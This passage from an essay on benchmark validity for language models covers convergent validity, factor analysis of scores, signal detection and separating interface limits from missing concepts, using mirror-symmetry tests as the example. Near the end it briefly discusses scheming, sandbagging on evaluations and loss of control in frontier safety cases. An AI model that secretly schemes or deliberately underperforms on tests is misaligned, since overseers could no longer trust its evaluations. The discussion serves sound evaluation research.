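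Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. Designers should define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, deal with the weaknesses of reused data, check whether models saw the questions in training, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Its designers wanted to measure reasoning, but a model can reason correctly and still multiply wrongly. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 17 × 24 − 9, for the scoring program to calculate. They would also measure reading comprehension separately, since the problems require it.

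A designer can follow the whole checklist and still not know what to conclude when a model fails. To interpret the failure, the designer needs a theory of what scores to expect if the model has the ability. Psychologists have two main ways of providing one.

### Predicting how scores should be related

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations among abilities and test scores. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should draw up such a network before they design a benchmark. In Freiesleben's example, a reasoning test should correlate with tests of working memory, because theory links the two abilities, but should not correlate with tests of emotional intelligence. Psychologists call these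 requirements convergent and discriminant validity.

If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because benchmark design is still immature. But the theory in this example describes how abilities are related in people, and they may be related differently in a model.

Predictions are most useful for finding interface limits when they compare formats. Suppose many models take two tests of mirror symmetry (whether a sequence is the same in both directions), one with strings of letters and one with lists of words, as well as a letter-counting test. If the letter-string test measures a grasp of symmetry, its scores should correlate more strongly with the word-list scores than with the letter-counting scores. The opposite result would suggest that the letter-string test mostly measures access to letters.

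Correlations across models are easy to misread, however, because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied this problem with the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The usual method for finding the abilities behind a set of scores assumes that

**x** = *L***f** + **e**,

where **x** is the list of one model's scores, **f** is a shorter list of its abilities, *L* is a table of how much each task depends on each ability, and **e** is error. With this method, a single factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns showed that it rose with model size and argues that it mostly stands for size.

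When Kearns let size influence the abilities directly, the largest three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. This version predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with an average error of 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The models are also less varied than their number suggests. When Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from the same leaderboard, they kept only 591 of 3,862.

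In Kearns's study, controlling for model size reduced the average correlation between the 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Evaluators should therefore predict which correlations will remain after they control for size. The remaining correlations may still partly reflect a shared format, since all of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice.

### From a score to a conclusion

The other approach starts with the conclusion that someone wants to draw. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as

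*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*,

which means that the measured scores *M* of a set of models *F*, together with some assumptions *A*, imply the conclusion *I*. The evaluator states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against them, and narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. Broader conclusions need more assumptions. Suppose that a model judges symmetry correctly in 90 percent of 200 strings of separated letters:

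| Conclusion | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| It would judge about 90% of similar strings correctly | The strings are a large enough random sample, and the model did not train on them |
| It would do about as well with other lengths and symbols | Scores hardly change when the format does |
| It can recognize mirror symmetry | The questions cover what the term means, and no shortcut answers them |
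| A company should use it to check designs for symmetry | The company can afford its errors |

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such an argument to a bridge, where one failing span can bring down the whole. Their main example is ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs computer vision researchers used for years to measure progress. When Recht and colleagues collected new photographs in the same way, models did 11 to 14 percent worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet therefore gives stronger support to claims about which model is better than to claims about how often a model is right. Similarly, "separating the letters helps this model" is a safer conclusion than "this model recognizes symmetry 90 percent of the time".

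In another of their examples, every model did poorly. In 2017 researchers submitted 160 statistical models to a challenge to predict how the lives of teenagers in more than 4,200 families would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, the best score for school grades was 0.19. This would show that grades are hard to predict in principle only if the models were varied enough, the data were plentiful and the survey had recorded everything relevant. When every language model fails a letter task, an evaluator likewise has to consider what the models have in common, and most of them receive text as tokens rather than individual letters.

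Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard than either approach. Borsboom considers a test valid only if the ability exists in the test-taker and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for complex abilities in language models, because researchers have mostly traced the internal mechanisms of narrow behaviours such as addition. Comparing two letters is also a narrow operation, so causal evidence is a more realistic goal for a symmetry test than for a test of general reasoning.

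### Stating the claim and checking the input

An evaluator who wants to test for mirror symmetry should begin by stating the claim. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish a background concept, which includes everything people mean by a term, from a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition. The test and its scores come after the definition. They observe that machine learning researchers tend to skip the definition. An evaluator needs one here because "symmetry" can refer to faces, wallpaper or equations. The definition could be that a sequence is mirror-symmetric if reversing it leaves it unchanged. The claim would then be that the model can recognize this property.

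The evaluator then checks that the answer can be recovered from what the model receives. For text, a simple program can do this with the token numbers and the vocabulary table. For images, the program should get the picture after the system has resized it. If the system shrinks 100 narrow stripes to a width of 64 pixels, neighbouring stripes merge, and we can't use a wrong answer to judge the model's understanding.

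A symmetry test can also be too easy. If half the strings are symmetric and the rest are random, the first and last letters of the random strings differ in 25 of 26 cases, so a model that compares only those two letters will be right about 98 percent of the time. A better test uses asymmetric strings with only one mismatched pair of letters, at a randomly chosen position. In eight-letter strings, which have four pairs, the same shortcut gives the right answer for all the symmetric strings but only a quarter of the others, or 62.5 percent overall.

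### Changing the form and the material

Matched forms of a question have the same pattern, answer and instructions. Evaluators can easily match the wrong property. In their long-document task, Larni and colleagues matched only the number of words. The random documents averaged 3,593 characters and the English ones 2,128, so a difference in scores could have come from character count alone.

The evaluator also needs to apply the same operation to different material. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) paired each of its main letter tasks with a word task, such as deleting a letter from a word and deleting a word from a sentence. Command-R+ scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. Since it could insert words, it must have understood what inserting means.

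A claim about understanding also requires testing a change that should help one task and harm another. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), a follow-up covering more languages, gave Llama 3.3 English text as single bytes, which should make working with letters easier and working with words harder. It also replaced each English letter with an Amharic character. The tokenizer splits most Amharic characters into bytes too, but the text no longer looks like English.

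| Input to Llama 3.3 | Swapping letters | Swapping words | Average of 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 12.7% | 90.9% | 75.2% |
| English as bytes | 29.0% | 6.6% | 39.4% |
| English in Amharic characters | 98.3% | 95.9% | 98.0% |

The crossover in the first two rows is weak evidence about the cause. With English bytes, the model sometimes wrote extra spaces or an endless string of ones, so part of the drop in word swapping was a failure to produce a proper answer. The disguised text shows that Llama can swap words when it reads bytes.

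Showing Llama the English letters raised its accuracy at swapping letters by only 16 points, while disguising the language as well raised it to almost 100 percent, so hidden letters were a small part of the problem. Edman and colleagues think that models are biased toward writing real words, and that this bias weakens when they don't recognize the language. If so, Llama's trouble with English letters was largely a use failure. However, English bytes are an unusual input and may have caused other problems.

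To test a model's understanding of mirror symmetry, the evaluator can ask about the order of letters in a string and the order of words in a list, and put spaces between all the letters in both. The spacing should make the letter question easier and the word question harder.

### Locating the failure

An evaluator can find the stage at which a model fails by replacing one stage's output with correct output, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave a weak model a stronger model's descriptions of pictures. For a row of coloured squares, for example, a program can list the colours from left to right. If the score rises, the model had trouble getting the colours from the picture. If the score stays low, the model has trouble at a later stage, and it may also misread the picture. The list must not identify matching squares, because that would give away the answer.

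Error patterns provide more detail than averages. In the palindrome test by Larni and colleagues, their smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, classified 69.75 percent of the English items correctly without worked examples. It correctly rejected 96.5 percent of the words that were not palindromes but recognized only 43.0 percent of those that were, so it was strongly biased toward answering "no".

Signal detection theory separates such a bias from the ability to tell two kinds of item apart, which it measures as

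*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The model accepts 43 percent of palindromes (*H*) and mistakenly accepts 3.5 percent of other words (*F*). Its *d*′ is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), or about 1.6, where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an unbiased model with this *d*′ would be right about 79 percent of the time. Almost 10 percentage points of the model's error rate are therefore due to its preference for "no".

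Internal evidence can show whether a model uses the information being tested. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a model may reproduce a human pattern of choices merely by reacting to a prompt's wording, which makes behaviour weak evidence about what the model represents. In a symmetry test with eight letters, the researcher could alter the model's activity so that the third letter registers as a different one. The answer should change from "yes" to "no". If the researcher then changes the sixth letter to match, the answer should return to "yes". If the model were only reacting to odd activity, there would be no reason to expect its answer to change back.

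### Testing people and fixing the predictions

People should take the test with the same instructions and worked examples as the model and, as far as possible, through the same interface. To imitate tokens, they could learn a code in which numbers stand for groups of letters, and judge symmetry from the numbers without looking up the code. If people who plainly understand symmetry also did badly, a model's failure with tokens would be weak evidence that it lacks the concept.

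Before running any model, the evaluator should write down the predictions, the smallest difference that would count as meaningful, and the statistical test. The test should be paired, such as McNemar's, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

### What each claim needs

Different explanations of a failure need different evidence, and so does a claim that the model understands the concept.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | What would defeat it |
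|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the interface | Repairing the input or answer format restores performance without supplying the answer, and an instruction alone does not | An equal gain from an irrelevant change, such as padding, or success in the original format after an instruction alone |
| Has it but does not use it | The model succeeds at the same operation elsewhere, and a prompt that adds no missing information restores performance here | Signs that the failed cases were harder, or that the prompt supplied something the model lacked |
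| Lacks the concept | It fails in several fair formats, including one with all suspected obstacles removed together, while people pass | Reliable success in any one fair format |
| Understands the concept | It succeeds with new items, in several formats and in new kinds of use, after the evaluator has blocked known shortcuts | A shortcut that explains the scores, or failure in a new use that remains after repairs to the interface |

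Researchers often make the second claim after finding only a gap between two scores, which is less evidence than the table requires. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognized what characters in stories believed or knew 99.4 percent of the time, but was right only 27.5 percent of the time when it had to use this knowledge to predict or judge their behaviour. The gap alone doesn't show that the model had everything it needed, because predicting behaviour takes more than knowing what someone believes. Several interventions closed part of the gap. A use failure is a good explanation for that part, provided the interventions didn't supply the missing reasoning.

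*Agentic Large Language Models* also raises the possibility that a model represents what others believe, but that these representations don't affect which actions it chooses. The book proposes testing this by altering the represented beliefs while the model plays a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, in which nobody asks about beliefs explicitly.

The cases in which a model fails to act may also be the hardest ones. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), four models had to keep shelves stocked while hidden problems disrupted the supply. All four detected 84 to 88 percent of the problems, but the shelves often still ran empty. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had diagnosed the problem than in weeks when it had missed it. Severe problems are probably both easier to notice and harder to fix, so a shortage after a correct diagnosis does not necessarily mean that the model failed to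 act.

### Five scores for mirror symmetry

Suppose an evaluator tests one model on 200 patterns of eight items each. Half the patterns are symmetric, and the other half have one mismatched pair. Each pattern appears in all five formats, and the model must answer "yes" or "no" immediately. The scores are invented.

| Format | Example | Correct | Share of the distance from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
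| Joined letters | kbrttrbk | 60% | 20% |
| Separated letters | k b r t t r b k | 90% | 80% |
| Word lists | lamp river stone cup cup stone river lamp | 91% | 82% |
| Images | a row of coloured squares | 55% | 10% |
| Described images | red blue green pink pink green blue red | 88% | 76% |

The evaluator can reject the claim that the model lacks the concept of mirror symmetry, as defined for this test, because the model succeeded reliably with separated letters and with word lists. Either result alone would be enough. The evaluator can't conclude that word lists are the easiest format for the model, because the three highest scores differ by at most 3 points and each has a standard error of about 2 points.

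The score for joined letters is better than guessing, which would produce 60 percent or more only about once in 350 tests. But a model that compared only the first and last letters would score about 62.5 percent, so this result may not involve checking all the letters for symmetry. The errors can show whether the model took this shortcut. If it did, it would detect nearly all mismatches in the outer pair and hardly any in the inner three.

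Separating the letters raised the score by 30 points, so most of the difficulty came from the joined form. Tokens may have hidden the letters, or the spaces may have prompted the model to go through the letters one by one, which it could have done anyway. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator should tell the model to spell each joined string before answering. A score of about 90 percent would point to a use failure, meaning that the model had access to the letters but did not use them. If the model misspelled the strings and stayed near 60 percent, an interface limit would be the better explanation.

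The image score could easily be the result of guessing. Listing the colours raised it to 88 percent, so the model can compare the colours once it has them in words. The evaluator should ask the model to write the list itself, to test whether it can get the colours from the picture. Accurate lists followed by correct answers would mean that the information had reached the model, but that it had failed to use it when it answered without a list. Inaccurate lists would suggest an interface limit, at least for pictures of this size and layout. The 88 percent score adds little evidence about the concept, because a list of colours is just another word list.

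Every repair helped, so these scores show no crossover. A general benefit, such as more computation on a longer input, could have contributed to both improvements. The test with separated letters in both strings and word lists would check for this in text.

Of the 200 patterns, the model still got 20 wrong as separated letters and 18 wrong as word lists. If these errors were unrelated, about 20 × 18 / 200 = 1.8 patterns should appear in both groups. If 12 did, the model would probably have a weakness in comparing sequences that changing the format doesn't fix.

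The scores do not support the claim that the model understands mirror symmetry, because all five formats ask the same yes-or-no question about eight items in a row. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a high score on a random sample of questions predicts a high score on more questions of the same kind, but expecting the model to succeed in other uses of the concept requires a further assumption.

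A claim that a model understands mirror symmetry would need a further test in which the model uses the concept in new ways. The evaluator could ask it to complete a symmetric sequence from its first half, repair an asymmetric sequence by changing one item, and tell a mirrored sequence from a repeated one, such as "lamp river lamp river". The evaluator could also remove the first item of a symmetric sequence and ask which item to remove from the end to restore the symmetry. The test should use word lists because the model is known to handle them, so a failure would be hard to blame on the input. If the model did well, the evaluator could say that the model understands mirror symmetry in sequences. A claim about symmetry in general would need further tests with two-dimensional patterns and other axes.

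### Cost and closed models

Testing 200 patterns in each of the five formats requires 1,000 short answers, which cost little to generate. Recruiting people and experimenting on a model's internal activity take much more time and money. The evaluator can therefore run the cheap comparisons first and stop if the results settle the claim. For example, if a model succeeds when the letters are separated, it isn't missing the concept, and experiments on its internal activity aren't needed to confirm this. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-designed set of questions can be more valid than a large one.

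Outsiders can't perform some of these steps on a closed model. Larni and colleagues left closed-tokenizer models out of their token analysis because it requires access to the tokenizer. Without access to a model's activations (its internal activity), researchers also can't probe them or change them to test their causal effects. They can still separate letters, use word lists, disguise a text in another script and describe pictures, because these methods need only ordinary input.

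Outside researchers without access to a model's internals may establish that it judges symmetry correctly when the letters are separated, but not that its tokenizer caused the failure with joined letters. A company that wants to make the stronger claim could run the internal tests itself or give outside researchers access.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

How much evidence is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, *m* the cost of wrongly assuming that it does not, and *f* the cost of unnecessary precautions. Assuming that the capability is absent has an expected cost of *pm*, and taking precautions has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*f*. Precautions are the cheaper choice whenever

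*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If missing the capability would be 99 times as bad as the other mistake, it is 1 percent. In the earlier example, the evaluator removed three bottlenecks without any improvement, and a 9 percent chance of hidden competence remained. That is low enough to conclude that a model can't count, but nine times too high to conclude that it can't help with an attack when the threshold is 1 percent.

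Google DeepMind has argued that a model is safe because it is unable to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers object that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and that its tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) were too narrow. They add that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a high-stakes decision when nobody can see how the model works.

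*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists similar weaknesses in an inability argument. For example, tools, memory and accumulated context might make a deployed model capable of stealth even if the tested model was not. The paper finds a strong case for dropping the inability argument and relying on controls, which are meant to limit the harm that even a capable model can do.

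An interface limit offers little protection if a model fails a dangerous task only because the answer is too long or the input is badly formatted, since a user may be able to fix the problem in minutes. Tests of dangerous capabilities should therefore give the model the most favourable interface available, including tools and repeated attempts. Even then, a model that fails 300 independent attempts out of 300 could still have a success rate of up to about 1 percent, and at that rate someone who tried 1,000 times might succeed ten times.

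Wrongly concluding that a model lacks a concept is the more serious mistake in these tests, but wrongly crediting a model with an ability can also be dangerous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines whether studies of risky behaviour have ruled out simpler explanations, such as memorization or simply following instructions. A hospital that wants to rely on a model's knowledge of drug interactions should examine the model's successes just as strictly. Anyone who vouches for the model should have to show that it succeeds with the hospital's own records, because success in a cleaner format won't help a patient whose record the model misreads.
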